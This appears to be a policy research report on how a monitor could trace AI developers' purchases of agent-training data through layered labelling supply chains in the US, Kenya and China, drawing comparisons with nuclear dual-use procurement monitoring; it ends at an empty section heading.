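Software can't yet reliably judge legal advice or a diagnosis, so developers still pay experts to write and check many tasks. The money often passes through several firms before it reaches the experts. The end client is the developer whose model trains on the data, and an expert three or four contracts away may not know who that is. A long chain makes it harder for a monitor to connect the work to a developer, but it also means more firms hold some record of the work.

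### From the developer to the worker

Nobody has published the full history of an order for agent tasks, from the developer down to the person who wrote the tasks. But reporters have documented the links separately, so a hypothetical order for 2,000 tasks in a simulated law office can illustrate the chain.

The developer's data team knows why it wants the tasks and writes a specification. The main vendor's account managers know who the client is because they send it invoices, and they know the full contents of the order. They know the order's purpose only as far as the developer explains it.

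The vendor then has to find lawyers, and some vendors recruit under other names. Scale AI has used two worker platforms, Remotasks and Outlier. Dzieza (2023) reported in *AI Is a Lot of Work* that Surge appeared to own several, including Get Hybrid, Task Up and Data Annotation. Critics have complained that Data Annotation discloses too little about its ownership, according to the encyclopedia entry *Surge AI*. A worker there might not know who the client or the vendor is.

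A vendor can have ordinary business reasons for using a separate brand. *Feeding the machine* describes Surge's platform as smaller than Remotasks, with more selective recruitment, stricter quality standards and pay of around $30 an hour. Still, a monitor with a list of large vendors might not recognize "Task Up" on a contractor's bank statement. The link is easy to find once someone investigates, because the brand and the vendor belong to the same company. In May 2025, annotators brought a class action against Surge over their employment status, and such a case can put the connection on the public record.

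Outside recruiters add another link to the chain. The copywriting job that attracted Katya, the Mercor contractor in Dzieza's later article, came from a LinkedIn post by a firm called Crossing Hurdles. The post led to a Mercor page that asked her to do an interview with an AI, which she did only weeks later, after a message invited her to apply to Mercor. Crossing Hurdles had to know that Mercor wanted copywriters, but not which developer wanted the copy.

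Chinese recruitment can also leave the end client unnamed. In July 2026 a finance-themed account circulated a job advertisement for the vendor TalentsAI. The advertisement sought experts in computing, medicine, science and finance to write scoring rubrics and long conversations, and it described the clients only as leading model laboratories.

If the vendor passes part of the order to a firm abroad, that firm sees its own share of the tasks and knows who pays it. Each worker knows one small part of the content in detail, and contractors' accounts show that workers often have to guess the rest.

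| Who | Knows the client? | Knows the purpose? | Knows the content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's data team | Yes | Yes | The specification and the finished tasks |
| Main vendor's managers | Yes | As far as the developer explains it | The whole order |
| Managers of a vendor's worker platform | Usually | No more than the vendor | Most of it |
| Outside recruiter | Probably only the vendor | Rarely | Job descriptions |
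| Offshore firm | Often only the firm above it | Rarely | Its share of the tasks |
| Individual worker | Often not | Usually a guess | A few tasks, in detail |

Any company in the chain can leave out the client's name because nobody further down needs it to do the work. But each company has to pass on the instructions, or the workers would not know what to write. This explains why Scale had so many client documents in open Google files.

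### Kenyan workers and their unknown clients

The chain can be much less formal than this. Dosunmu and Waithira (2025) investigated such a chain for the news site Rest of World in *The Hidden Kenyan Workers Training China's AI Models*, and spoke to ten annotators. One of them, Ken, worked in Nairobi, deciding whether short clips, such as waves on a beach or a woman stretching into a yoga pose, were in slow motion.

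Several layers of subcontractors stood between video labelers in Kenya and the companies that wanted the labels, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI firms build shadow workforce in Kenya*. The workers guessed who those companies were from the content of the videos. Recruiters hired them through WhatsApp, without contracts. The workers, many of them students, did shifts of up to 12 hours for as little as 700 shillings, or about $5.42.

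Such guesses are weak evidence. Chinese captions, for example, would suggest that a clip came from a Chinese platform, but a developer in another country could have licensed it. The work also had no obvious connection to agents, since labels for slow motion are useful mainly for models that recognize or generate video. The investigation is better evidence of how a chain can operate with almost no paperwork than of what any Chinese developer was training.

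These workers had no contracts for a monitor to inspect, but they were paid through their phones, and mobile-payment companies keep records. Those records might show one person sending small sums to hundreds of others every day, which would identify the local organizer but not the client. AFP reports that Kenya has no law regulating data-annotation work, so a monitor probably could not start from an official register of labelling firms.

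Workers with formal jobs have had more success tracing their clients. The African Content Moderators Union and Personaldata.io, a Swiss non-profit, used legal requests for workers' personal data to map the chains that employed them. *How Big Tech hides its outsourced African workforce* (Wangari and Vaidyanathan) reports that the map covers workers in 39 African countries and outsourcing firms in the United States, Europe and Asia. Some chains led to Meta, OpenAI and Samsung, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

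The union and its partner had no power to search offices, so a regulator should be able to trace clients at least as well as they did. Some intermediaries did not answer their requests adequately, and one missing answer in the middle of a chain can leave the client unknown.

### An order for 5 million yuan

In November 2026 Z Finance described an order that passed through three intermediaries in China. A leading developer in Beijing wanted 100,000 questions and answers on law, medicine and programming. It budgeted 50 yuan for each, or 5 million yuan (about $740,000) in all.

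The main contractor kept nearly 40 percent for profit and management and passed the work to firms in regional data parks in cities such as Datong, Baoding and Pingdingshan. Those firms kept about half of what they received. They split the order among campus agents and people who run chat groups for part-time workers, who gave it to students at lower-ranked colleges.

| Who receives the money | Yuan per item | Total for 100,000 items |
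|---|---|---|
| Main contractor | 50 | 5 million |
| Regional firms | 30 | 3 million |
| Campus agents and group organizers | 12–15 | 1.2–1.5 million |
| Students | 1.5–3 | 150,000–300,000 |

The students therefore received 3 to 6 percent of the developer's budget. Nobody would write a careful answer to a medical question for that pay. The developer usually checked only 3 to 5 percent of a delivery, so the contractors polished the first 5 percent and generated the rest with a script. If the account is right, the developer got about 5,000 properly made items and in effect paid 1,000 yuan for each.

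If the developer had checked 3,000 items at random, about 2,850 would have been padding, and it could hardly have missed the problem. The trick works only if the inspectors check the beginning of the file or the contractors can predict which items they will check. Z Finance credits the story to the Chinese technology publication 硅星人 and names neither the developer nor the contractors. The story describes how subcontracting can go wrong, but it can't show how often 95 percent of an order is padding.

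The order was also for questions and answers, which are easier to fake than agent tasks. A made-up legal answer may look real until a lawyer reads it. The developer can find out within minutes whether a programming task's grader works. Tasks for law or consulting agents fall in between, because software can check that the files open but not that the scoring rules make sense. A developer that needs working environments therefore has good reason to keep the chain short.

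Even without subcontractors, vendors face a related choice between full-time staff and freelancers. He Yunzhong, a researcher at Scale AI, told the podcast 硅谷101 that full-time staff do better work but limit how quickly a vendor can change direction. Freelancers are more flexible, but the vendor has to put more effort into checking each person's work.

Some large Chinese developers have begun to recruit professionals directly, and at least one recruit has publicly named the client. 脑极体, a Chinese technology publication, describes a November 2026 social-media post in which a lawyer said Tencent had paid 100 yuan just for a signature.

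### Data that exists before its buyer does

Off-the-shelf data can hide the end client even when only one vendor is involved. Suppose a vendor has lawyers write a set of tasks in March and sells it to three developers in June. The lawyers finished their work before there was a client. A monitor could question every lawyer and get honest, complete answers without learning who trained on the tasks. Only the vendor's sales records would connect the tasks with a buyer.

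Mercor's vice-president Chirag Mahapatra told 硅星人Pro that some datasets go to several buyers where the agreements allow it, so several orders can cover the cost of experts, software and checking. Vendors also have a reason to look for new customers because they can hardly sell the same material to one customer twice.

Brokers can separate the maker from the buyer further. He Yunzhong, the Scale AI researcher, described such brokers to 硅谷101, giving the example of someone in Hollywood who has a lot of copyrighted material and knows how to sell it. Z Finance describes a similar trade in China, where some middlemen can win orders from large developers but produce nothing, while others have data but don't know how to sell it.

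Vendors also resell the output of other companies' models. According to Z Finance, some firms use large numbers of accounts to collect reasoning from leading models, clean up the format and sell it as a premium product. Jinyan Su, a post-training researcher it cites, says many small vendors make recordings of browser and computer use in a similar way, often with free personal accounts. These recordings are trajectories, which can be used to train agents. The company whose model produced them would see the vendor's accounts but not the developer that bought the recordings. Its usage records would therefore help a monitor less than if the developer had used the model itself.

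Adaptation makes the origin of data harder to establish, as the dispute over Mercor's Chinese sales shows. According to RB.ru, Foody has confirmed that the company has Chinese clients but says they account for less than 1 percent of revenue. If Mercor sold those clients data made for OpenAI or Anthropic, as rivals alleged, a contractor could have correctly believed that a project was for an American developer and still have helped to train a Chinese model. The contractor's denial, though sincere, would then not rule out Chinese use of the data.

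A monitor with both sets of tasks could look for shared peculiarities, such as the same invented mining company or the same mistake in the graders. If there are any, one set probably derives from the other or both come from a common original. That would point to the vendor but would not show which developer had trained on the tasks.

### Does a longer chain keep the secret better?

Each extra firm makes it harder to trace the developer from a witness. Suppose a monitor starts with a worker four steps from the developer, and each step has an 80 percent chance of revealing the next name up the chain. The chance of reaching the developer is 0.8^4, or about 41 percent, compared with 80 percent if the monitor starts with the main vendor, one step away. In practice the steps are not independent, since a regulator that can compel one firm to name its client can often compel others in the same country.

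The developer also loses control over its information as the chain grows. It can choose a discreet main vendor, but that vendor may choose the next firm, and so on. In the Beijing order, the instructions for a developer's legal and medical data ended up in college dormitories. Anyone there could have posted them online, even though most of the people could not have named the client.

A codename that a student remembers may also appear on an invoice higher up the chain, next to the developer's name, so combining information from two levels can reveal more than either piece alone. Journalists have also used job postings, as the title of GIJN's *Analyzing Job Posting Data to Investigate the African Labor Behind AGI Hype* indicates. A recruiter who leaves out the client's name still has to describe the job well enough to attract the right people.

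For a developer training an agent, poor quality may be the bigger problem. Padded answers waste computing power, and faulty graders reinforce the wrong behaviour. Subcontracting is therefore more practical for large amounts of simple work, such as labelling clips, than for complicated tasks that need repeated correction. If developers training agents in secret bought mainly complicated tasks, their subcontracting chains might be shorter than those in the Kenyan video work, though nobody has compared the two.

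### What one firm's accounts could show

The Beijing order illustrates what a monitor could reconstruct with legal access to a single firm. The main contractor's books would contain the developer's name, the price of 50 yuan, the specification and the firms that received the work. Nearly the only thing missing would be what the developer did with the data.

If one regional firm had taken the whole order, its books would show 3 million yuan received from the main contractor and 1.2 to 1.5 million paid to agents. The monitor could work out the subjects, the dates and the approximate number of items from these books, but not the developer's name or how much the developer had paid. If ten campus agents shared the work equally, each agent's records would cover 10,000 items and include a list of students.

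Item counts would be better than payments for matching these records. Payments shrink at every step because each firm takes a share, but 100,000 items should still add up to 100,000 at the next level. The wording of the instructions may also stay the same. Neither the counts nor the wording would help much if the main contractor had combined similar orders from three developers, because the regional firm might then have a single contract for all of them. The counts would also greatly exaggerate the amount of usable training data if most of the items were padding.

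The monitor would also need records for individual projects. 茄子 reports that Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, but the monitor could not tell from this company-wide figure which customer's money paid for which contractor's work.

Identity checks between business partners do not by themselves reveal the end client. In July 2025, China's National Data Bureau and its market regulator issued a model contract for outsourced data processing that advises both sides to check each other's identity before doing business. The contract is voluntary, and a firm that followed the advice would know only its immediate customer and supplier. It would learn the end client's name only if a firm higher in the chain disclosed it, either voluntarily or because a contract or law required it.

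Chains that cross borders add a problem of jurisdiction. A Kenyan regulator with full access to a local firm might find that an American vendor sent the work. To learn who ordered it, the regulator would need the vendor's cooperation or help from the American authorities.

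## How much can foreign monitors see of China's data-labelling industry?

A foreign regulator cannot demand records from a labelling firm in Chengdu or a developer in Hangzhou, so it has to rely on what Chinese officials, companies and journalists publish. They publish a lot, because the government wants the industry to grow and the start-ups want investors. A careful reader can learn what kinds of data China is producing, but seldom what a particular developer has bought.

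### What the government wants

The national policy on data labelling dates from 26 December 2024. In NDRC's *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission and Other Ministries* (2025), China's economic planning ministry and three other government bodies set a target for the industry to grow more than 20 percent a year by 2027. They offered tax relief and vouchers for data and computing, and called for "labeling bases" where firms would cluster. Seven cities, including Chengdu, Shenyang, Hefei and Changsha, had the task of building such bases, according to 环球网's *国家首次系统谋划 这一新兴产业年均复合增长率将超20%*, an article on a Chinese news site.

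The 3 June 2026 plan from the National Data Administration, the agency in charge of data policy, relates more closely to agent training. The plan calls for professionals to do the expert labelling needed for RL and for instruction tuning (supervised training on instructions and good responses). It also calls for more datasets for planning complex tasks, long chains of reasoning and carrying out decisions, and names agents as the intended use. According to the People's Daily, officials said in November that labelling was moving from simple labels to annotating whole processes.

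The government is therefore openly promoting the kind of data that a ban on autonomous agents would make suspicious. But the plan is national and would exist whether or not a given developer was training agents, so it provides almost no evidence about any one developer (a likelihood ratio of about 1).

Chinese officials can see more than they publish. *Databases Centralized for AI Development* (Hoffman 2026) describes a national platform, on trial since April 2026, that lets the authorities manage a catalogue of datasets and monitor their construction. State-supervised data exchanges log transactions and verify participants, and the exchanges must by law give data to the security services on demand. 每经网 reports that at a meeting in October, the National Data Administration called for a survey of firms connected with the labelling cities and of the datasets they will need.

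Officials encourage firms to register labelled datasets but do not appear to require it, so an environment that a start-up sold privately to Tencent might never be registered. Even so, the Chinese government could probably find out much more about this market than any foreigner could. A treaty body would gain more from the government's cooperation than from reading public documents more closely.

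### Platforms and start-ups

Two of the largest developers recruit experts through their own platforms. ByteDance launched Xpert in 2025, and Alibaba launched Siriser in January 2026. Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026), which draws on reporting by Rest of World, says a task can take hours and pays 100 to 500 yuan (about $15 to $74). Siriser recruits teachers, mechanical engineers and composers. Xpert's claimed total of more than 50,000 experts is unaudited and doesn't show how many are active.

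At these rates, experts would earn a total of 193,000 to 964,000 yuan (about $28,000 to $142,000) for writing 1,928 tasks, the number in Mercor's experiment. The same number of ten-hour tasks would cost $1 million to $7.7 million at American rates. The Chinese tasks may be shorter, and the yuan total excludes the cost of building the environments and graders. But a monitor could hardly find such a small payment to experts in the accounts of Alibaba or ByteDance.

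Experts on these platforms know who runs them, whereas many of Mercor's contractors have to guess who the client is. However, Novaknown reports that Siriser's user agreement lets Alibaba sell what experts submit without asking them again, so an engineer who wrote a task for Alibaba might help to train another company's model.

China also has new vendors that resemble the American environment builders. One of them, UniPat, was less than a year old in September 2026, when it was reportedly negotiating to raise about $300 million at a $2.5 billion valuation. According to 硅星人Pro, Alibaba was said to be leading the investment, with Tencent and Sequoia China taking part. UniPat's founder, Li Kuan, had worked on training and training data for Alibaba's Qwen models. If the reports are right, ByteDance might avoid UniPat for the same reason that developers may have left Scale AI after Meta's investment.

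Humanlaya, another new vendor, looks for the records of bankrupt companies that had about 100 employees at their peak, so it can reconstruct how they worked. Copula Lab, whose founder used to run the agent business at the developer MiniMax, is making long financial tasks in Chinese. A record of user behaviour reportedly costs 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, so an order for 10,000 records would cost 10 million to 30 million yuan.

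A data supplier told 硅星人Pro that DeepSeek had created a data-purchasing position, while Moonshot seldom bought from outsiders. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had all increased their outside purchases in 2026. The remark about Moonshot is weak evidence against Kourabi and Patel's belief that the company bought environments from Surge, because one supplier can't know about all of Moonshot's deals.

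### How large is the market?

Published estimates range from 1 billion to 80 billion yuan. The lowest is from Z Finance, which reports that Chinese budgets for advanced data total only 1 to 2 billion yuan. The highest is an official-sounding estimate for the whole labelling industry in 2023. Forbes gives a second-hand figure of $500 million, or about 3.4 billion yuan.

| Estimate | Period | What it appears to cover | Source |
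|---|---|---|---|
| 80 billion yuan | 2023 | The whole labelling industry | 环球网 |
| 12.3 billion yuan | 2025 | AI training datasets in China | 环球网, citing Accenture and others |
| 7.8 billion yuan | 2026 | Training data | Rest of World |
| 3.4 billion yuan | One year | Six Chinese developers' spending with American data-labelling firms | Forbes |
| 1–2 billion yuan | 2026 | Chinese budgets for advanced data | Z Finance |

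The first figure could be so large because of how it defines labelling. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2025), a state research institute, distinguishes a narrow sense, turning human knowledge into something a machine can read, from a broad sense that includes filtering, cleaning and checking data. The NDRC's policy uses the broad sense, and the 80 billion yuan figure probably does too. That figure would then include a great deal of work for self-driving cars, factories and hospitals. If the industry has grown by 20 percent a year since 2023, it is now worth about 138 billion yuan, and the 7.8 billion yuan for training data would be about 6 percent of it.

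The two figures for training data are harder to reconcile. If they measured the same thing, the market would have shrunk by more than a third between 2025 and 2026, while vendors' valuations were rising sharply. Perhaps the larger figure, for 2025, includes data that ordinary companies buy for their own models. The arithmetic in its source is also doubtful, because the article gives a growth rate of about 28 percent a year for the world market, but its own figures for 2025 and 2032 imply about 25 percent.

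The $500 million (3.4 billion yuan) going to American vendors is consistent with the 7.8 billion yuan if that figure counts only what Chinese vendors earn, which would exclude money paid to Surge or Mercor. The $500 million is harder to reconcile with Z Finance's estimate. If the one to two billion yuan covers everything that Chinese developers spend on advanced data, at least 1.4 billion yuan of the money going to American vendors must be for simpler work. That seems unlikely, since Chinese firms can do simple labelling more cheaply. Either Z Finance counted only purchases inside China, or one of the two estimates is wrong.

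Traceable sales to China by Mercor and AfterQuery total $75 million to $84 million, or 0.5 billion to 0.6 billion yuan. This would fall well within Z Finance's range, which is a modest reason to suspect that the $500 million figure is too high. But Z Finance relies on unnamed insiders, and several American vendors' sales to China are unknown.

Z Finance's estimate is still the most relevant of the five for a monitor interested in agents, because only it tries to separate advanced data from the rest. Its one to two billion yuan would pay for 33 to 200 orders of 10 million to 30 million yuan each, few enough for an investigator with access to the contracts to read them all. If ByteDance's payments to experts on Xpert count as an internal cost, the estimate would not include them. Those payments would come to 180 million yuan a year if each of the 50,000 experts did one 300-yuan task a month.

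Investors expect the market to grow quickly. UniPat's reported valuation is about 17 billion yuan, more than eight times the upper end of Z Finance's estimate of the whole country's annual budget.

### What would a fluent reader still not see?

A foreign monitor may miss information because it is in Chinese, because companies everywhere keep it confidential, or because someone in China has a particular reason to hide it. If a reader in Beijing can easily find information that a reader in Washington misses, the obstacle is mainly language. If American vendors hide the same kind of information, the cause is probably ordinary commercial confidentiality.

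Readers who depend on English versions of Chinese policy miss important details. The official digest *National Data Administration Launches Six Major Actions* (People's Posts and Telecommunications News, 2026) mentions "in-depth expert participation" in labelling but leaves out instruction tuning and RL. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology publishes full translations, but they take time. It finished translating the April draft of the plan, the National Data Administration's *Implementation Plan* (2026), on 15 July, five weeks after the final text came out. The draft called for experts to be certified and registered, but the final version mentions only certification. A monitor who relied on the translation might expect a register of experts that the government had dropped from its plan.

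A monitor can overcome this barrier with a few Chinese-speaking analysts or a good language model, but similar names can still cause mistakes. For example, the vendor 智能知识 prepares tasks with software called Xpert Studio, which is easy to mistake for part of ByteDance's Xpert.

A monitor who reads Chinese would find some specific requests for data. In June 2026, Beijing's economy and information technology bureau published a list of 65 datasets that organizations wanted (北京市经济和信息化局, *2026年第三批高质量数据集需求清单*, 2026). One was for post-training an agent that draws up construction schedules, warns of delays and adjusts the plan. Another was a set of university-level science questions that a specified model answers correctly no more than 45 percent of the time. Buyers of RL tasks set similar difficulty limits. More than half of the list concerned robots or medicine, and only the construction request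 mentioned post-training an agent. The list doesn't name the buyers, so a monitor couldn't tell from it who wanted the construction agent.

Local announcements often name the vendor instead. 环球网 reports that the firm 本原智数 built a 300-person branch in Guiyang within six months and planned to employ more than 1,000 people in 2026. The article describes staff marking cars and pedestrians for self-driving systems, which has little to do with office agents. Shanghai's data bureau has invited proposals for two-year dataset projects (上海市数据局, 2025). The NDRC also wants labelling services included in government procurement, which should produce more public tenders. But these would cover work for government departments, and a private developer can order tasks without publishing a tender.

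Job advertisements give more direct evidence about developers. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* used them to study companies including Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. One ByteDance post required work with Nvidia's CUDA software, which suggested that the company still depended on Nvidia chips. A monitor could likewise look for advertisements for jobs buying data or building environments, though a ban would give developers a reason to stop posting them.

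Outsiders in China can't see the contracts, client lists or tasks inside Siriser and Xpert either. Surge and AfterQuery also refuse to name customers, so a Chinese vendor's secrecy about its clients is weak evidence that it is hiding anything unusual. The Chinese podcast 硅谷101 called the data industry extremely opaque to outsiders in its introduction to an episode largely about American vendors.

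Z Finance reports that suppliers in the Chinese market have secretly promised shares or a cut of the proceeds to people who influence developers' purchases. Anyone involved in such a deal would want to hide its records to conceal the kickback, even if the developer had no undeclared agent. A monitor who found a missing contract or a middleman with no obvious function would have to consider this explanation first.

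The Chinese government considers the country's production of agent data an achievement, so it has had no reason so far to conceal it. A ban would give it a reason. If the National Data Administration then dropped agents from its next plan, a foreign reader could not tell whether China had stopped producing such data or only stopped writing about it.

### What could a Chinese monitor see of the United States?

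A Chinese monitor would face much the same limits, but would probably learn more about individual American companies. Reporters have obtained Mercor's financial documents, contractors have sued Mercor and Surge, and leaks have linked vendors to Google, xAI and Anthropic. Chinese journalists relay much of this. 硅谷101 told its listeners that AfterQuery's reported valuation had risen from $300 million in April 2026 to $3.2 billion in September. In an interview, a Scale AI researcher described how the large vendors differ. 硅星人Pro interviewed a vice-president of Mercor and published the company's estimate that leading developers have so far obtained only 2 to 5 percent of the data they need, though Mercor has an interest in that number being low.

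| Evidence | A foreigner looking at China | A Chinese monitor looking at the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Government documents | Detailed plans for labelling and agent data | No comparable national plan for the labelling industry |
| Vendors' finances | Rumoured funding rounds and rough estimates | Leaked accounts and announced funding rounds |
| Workers | Anonymous interviews | Interviews, a survey and lawsuits |
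| Contracts and client lists | Closed | Closed, apart from leaks |
| Developers' own platforms | Closed, apart from published terms | Closed, apart from leaks |

A Chinese monitor would have trouble placing its own people among the workers on American labelling platforms. According to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, workers in China cannot use these platforms, and those who disguise their location risk losing their accounts. The monitor could instead question contractors in Kenya or another country where American vendors recruit.

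A Chinese monitor could also ask Chinese developers that buy from American vendors, such as Tencent and Alibaba, which can request samples and prices. Vendors' standard packages may grow out of earlier American projects, so their contents could give the monitor a rough idea of what American developers had been ordering, though not which developers had ordered it. An American monitor could learn about Chinese developers in the same way if American companies bought from Chinese vendors. This may become possible because the NDRC has encouraged Chinese firms to take on labelling work from abroad.

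## What does the monitoring of dual-use nuclear purchases teach?

Nuclear inspectors have decades of experience with evidence from purchases. A country that wants a secret bomb programme usually has to buy metals, machine tools and electronics abroad. Most of these goods are dual-use, meaning ordinary industries need them too, so a purchase alone rarely shows what the buyer intends. Governments have still learned from such purchases, but they have also drawn at least one disastrous conclusion from them.

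### Lists, refusals and odd enquiries

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, at first controlled only goods made specially for nuclear work. It added rules for dual-use goods in 1991 and 1992. As the group explains in *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?*, one country (Iraq) had bought dual-use items that the rules did not cover and used them to build the controlled equipment itself. The first dual-use list had 67 categories, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*.

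The list usually covers an item only above a technical threshold, such as a certain strength or purity, so a buyer can order something slightly below it. Governments therefore also use "catch-all" controls, which let them stop unlisted goods that are suitable for weapons. *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel* (Albright and Stricker, 2016) describes how members of the group tell each other when they refuse a sale, whether the item is listed or falls under a catch-all control. A country that wants to sell the same or a similar item to the refused buyer must first ask the country that refused. BXA, then the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, called this the "no undercut" policy.

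The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries use nuclear material peacefully, came to this work later. It set up a trade analysis unit in November 2004, after the exposure of Libya's secret programme, and in 2006 the unit began asking governments to pass on what their companies knew. Tarvainen (2009), who headed the unit, explains in *Unfair Trade* that a country with an undeclared programme has to buy sensitive items on the open market, which leaves traces. The unit was interested in refused exports and unfulfilled enquiries, so an attempt to buy could be evidence even if no sale followed. Marinova (2014) reports in *Analysis of Nuclear Relevant Information on International Procurement and Industrial Activities* that by 2014 several governments were supplying complete details of enquiries that expert suppliers had received. Some of those enquiries did not properly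 explain what the goods were for.

Analysts also use ordinary trade statistics, in which every type of product has a customs code. In *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst*, Mead follows an analyst who compares a country's declarations with public records of its trade, checking quantities, dates, names and addresses. If the two don't match, the IAEA may ask the country for an explanation or send inspectors.

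The Institute for Science and International Security's *Detecting and Disrupting Illicit Nuclear Trade after A.Q. Khan* points out that the number of secret buying operations is unknown, so nobody can calculate what share of them is caught or say how well the monitoring works. Cooperation has also been patchy. Tarvainen writes that a committee of the agency's board could not agree to ask all members for trade information, and that in 2009 the agency still did not regularly receive the suppliers' notices of refused sales.

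### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan ran Pakistan's programme to build centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that can enrich uranium for bombs. He began with stolen designs and a list of about 100 suppliers, which he took from the enrichment company Urenco in the Netherlands, according to the Arms Control Association. Pakistan's industry could not make the machines unaided, so Khan bought abroad. Pakistan used embassies, front companies and false end users (firms that pretended the goods were for them), according to a book review in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

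Khan later turned this buying network into a selling one. Albright and Hinderstein's *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (2006) reports that Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges in the late 1990s. Each had about 100 different components, so the network needed roughly a million parts.

The Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004) describes how Khan's associate B.S.A. Tahir, a Dubai businessman, contracted some of the parts out to SCOPE, an engineering firm near Kuala Lumpur with about 30 permanent staff. SCOPE's staff thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. The firm bought 300 tonnes of aluminium in uncontrolled grades and made 14 types of component, which it shipped to Dubai in four stages. A packing list named one Dubai company, but the goods went to another. Tahir's consultant at the factory,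 Urs Tinner, took back each drawing when a part was finished and deleted the computer files. He said he was protecting trade secrets, and the staff believed him.

The police concluded that SCOPE's managers had not known what they were making. Malaysia had an interest in clearing a local firm, but the conclusion is plausible. The police showed photographs of the parts to Malaysian nuclear specialists, who said they could not confirm that the parts belonged to a centrifuge without seeing a significant portion of the assembly.

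In October 2003, American and British intelligence agencies worked with German and Italian authorities to divert the ship BBC China to Italy. Investigators found centrifuge parts in wooden boxes that still had SCOPE's logo on them. Police recorded nine types of parts, totaling about 25,000 pieces, or 2.5 percent of the million that Libya's order required. Three of the types came in lots of exactly 2,208, which suggests they were matching sets for the same number of machines.

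No supplier's suspicion led to the seizure, as far as these accounts show. Western agencies had watched Khan since the late 1970s, and the CIA had penetrated a Malaysian company in the supply chain, according to the Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology*. Delivery notes and packing lists later helped investigators reconstruct the trade. The IAEA had also noticed weak signs in Libya, but Tarvainen says it had no clear idea whether they mattered. Tahir told the police that the seizure missed another supplier's goods for Libya on the same ship, and that a further shipment reached Libya after the search.

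Libya's first major purchase was in 1997, so exposing its dealings with Khan took about six years. That was still soon enough, because by December 2003 Libya had many components but none of the special steel rotor tubes it had ordered, and it could not assemble complete machines of the type it wanted.

### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In early 2001 American intelligence agencies learned that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes from Hong Kong, The New York Times later reported, based on a Senate investigation. Iraq tried to acquire over 100,000 in total, according to Albright's *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes* (2003). The alloy was strong enough for centrifuge rotors. The CIA concluded that the tubes had little use except enriching uranium, and that their dimensions matched a published centrifuge design from the 1950s. Specialists at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were for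 ordinary artillery rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau also disagreed with the CIA.

Officials who argued for war cited the CIA's view and played down the dissent, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. In March 2003, the month of the invasion, the head of the IAEA reported that he had no evidence that the tubes were for anything other than rockets. The Senate committee reached the same conclusion in 2004. Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* explains that the committee also found that the tubes did not match any version of the old centrifuge design.

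The order was real, and the tubes could have become centrifuge parts with some modification. The CIA mistakenly treated this possible use as the probable one. The likelihood ratio depends on how often a rocket-builder would place the same order, and the CIA wrongly believed that no rocket-builder would. A monitor who assumed that only agents need practice in a simulated office would make the same mistake about a developer of permitted assistants.

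Iraq's behaviour made the mistake easier to make. A book passage reproduced by National Review says that after the authorities seized a shipment, an Iraqi agent claimed the tubes were for race-car parts in Lebanon. This was a lie, but UN sanctions barred Iraq from buying the tubes for any purpose, including rockets. An Iraqi rocket-builder had as much reason to lie as a bomb-builder, so the lie was almost no evidence of what the tubes were for. Lawful developers also have reasons to hide data purchases, so a false name on an order would not by itself show undeclared agent training.

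### Iran's declared channel

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran dealt with ambiguous purchases differently, by letting Iran buy listed dual-use goods only through an official procurement channel. Importing listed goods by any other route broke the rules, whatever Iran wanted them for.

*Annex IV* of the agreement, published by the EU's diplomatic service, sets out the procedure. The exporter's government submitted a proposal that named the item, the seller, the buyer, the intended use and the place of use, with a certificate signed by an Iranian authority. A working group that included Iran and the six other countries in the agreement had up to 30 working days to consider it, and the UN Security Council made the final decision. For dual-use items, the exporter's government had the right to check in Iran that the buyer was using them as promised.

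The channel opened in January 2016 and received few proposals. Lincy and Mostatabi (2018), in *Illicit Nuclear Trade Continues Despite Procurement Channel*, counted 37 by mid-2018. The total was 44 by December 2019, according to Pecsteen de Buytswerve (2019) in the *Eighth six-month report of the Facilitator*, and 52 five years later. Frazier (2024) reports the proposals' outcomes in the *Eighteenth six-month report of the Facilitator*.

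| Outcome by December 2024 | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Approved | 37 |
| Not approved | 5 |
| Withdrawn | 10 |
| Total | 52 |

A decision took 50 days on average. The United States left the agreement in May 2018, and use of the channel dwindled. By May 2025 the working group had met 99 times and had nothing to review, according to the UN Security Council's *Report of the Joint Commission to the Security Council* (2025). In September 2025 France, Germany and the United Kingdom brought back the UN's earlier sanctions, including restrictions on nuclear-related trade, as Nichols (2025) reports in *UN Arms Embargo, Other Sanctions Reimposed on Iran Over Nuclear Programme*.

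Outsiders did catch some trade that bypassed the channel. In April 2018 the United Arab Emirates told the UN that it had seized four shipments bound for Iran. They contained 40 pieces of tungsten, ten capacitors, a titanium rod and a mass spectrometer, an instrument for identifying substances. The UAE had to show only that the items met the list's criteria and lacked approval. Proving that Iran wanted them for a bomb would have been much harder, because all of them have ordinary industrial uses.

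A breach of the channel was still weak evidence of a secret weapons programme. Some exporters may not have understood the rules, and UN officials responded partly by explaining them. The Washington Institute's *Iran's Procurement Channel (Part 1)* adds that Iranian firms kept their old evasion networks because they had trouble finding foreign banks and suppliers even when trade was legal. A lawful buyer might therefore have used such a network out of habit or necessity.

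The small number of proposals was also hard to interpret. Albright and Stricker (2018), in *Iran Nuclear Deal Procurement Channel Update*, found that China, a traditional route for illicit supplies to Iran, had not used the channel. They suspected that some Chinese sales were bypassing it. But American sanctions discouraged lawful trade after 2018, so the later fall in proposals did not show that cheating had increased.

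Approved purchases needed checking too. Of the first 16 proposals, six named Iran's car industry as the user, and Albright and Stricker note that Iran had previously used that industry as a front. Agencies often had one to five days each to review a proposal. When Albright and Stricker updated their study in 2017, they knew of no country that had gone to Iran to check how a buyer was using the goods.

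### How well does the comparison hold?

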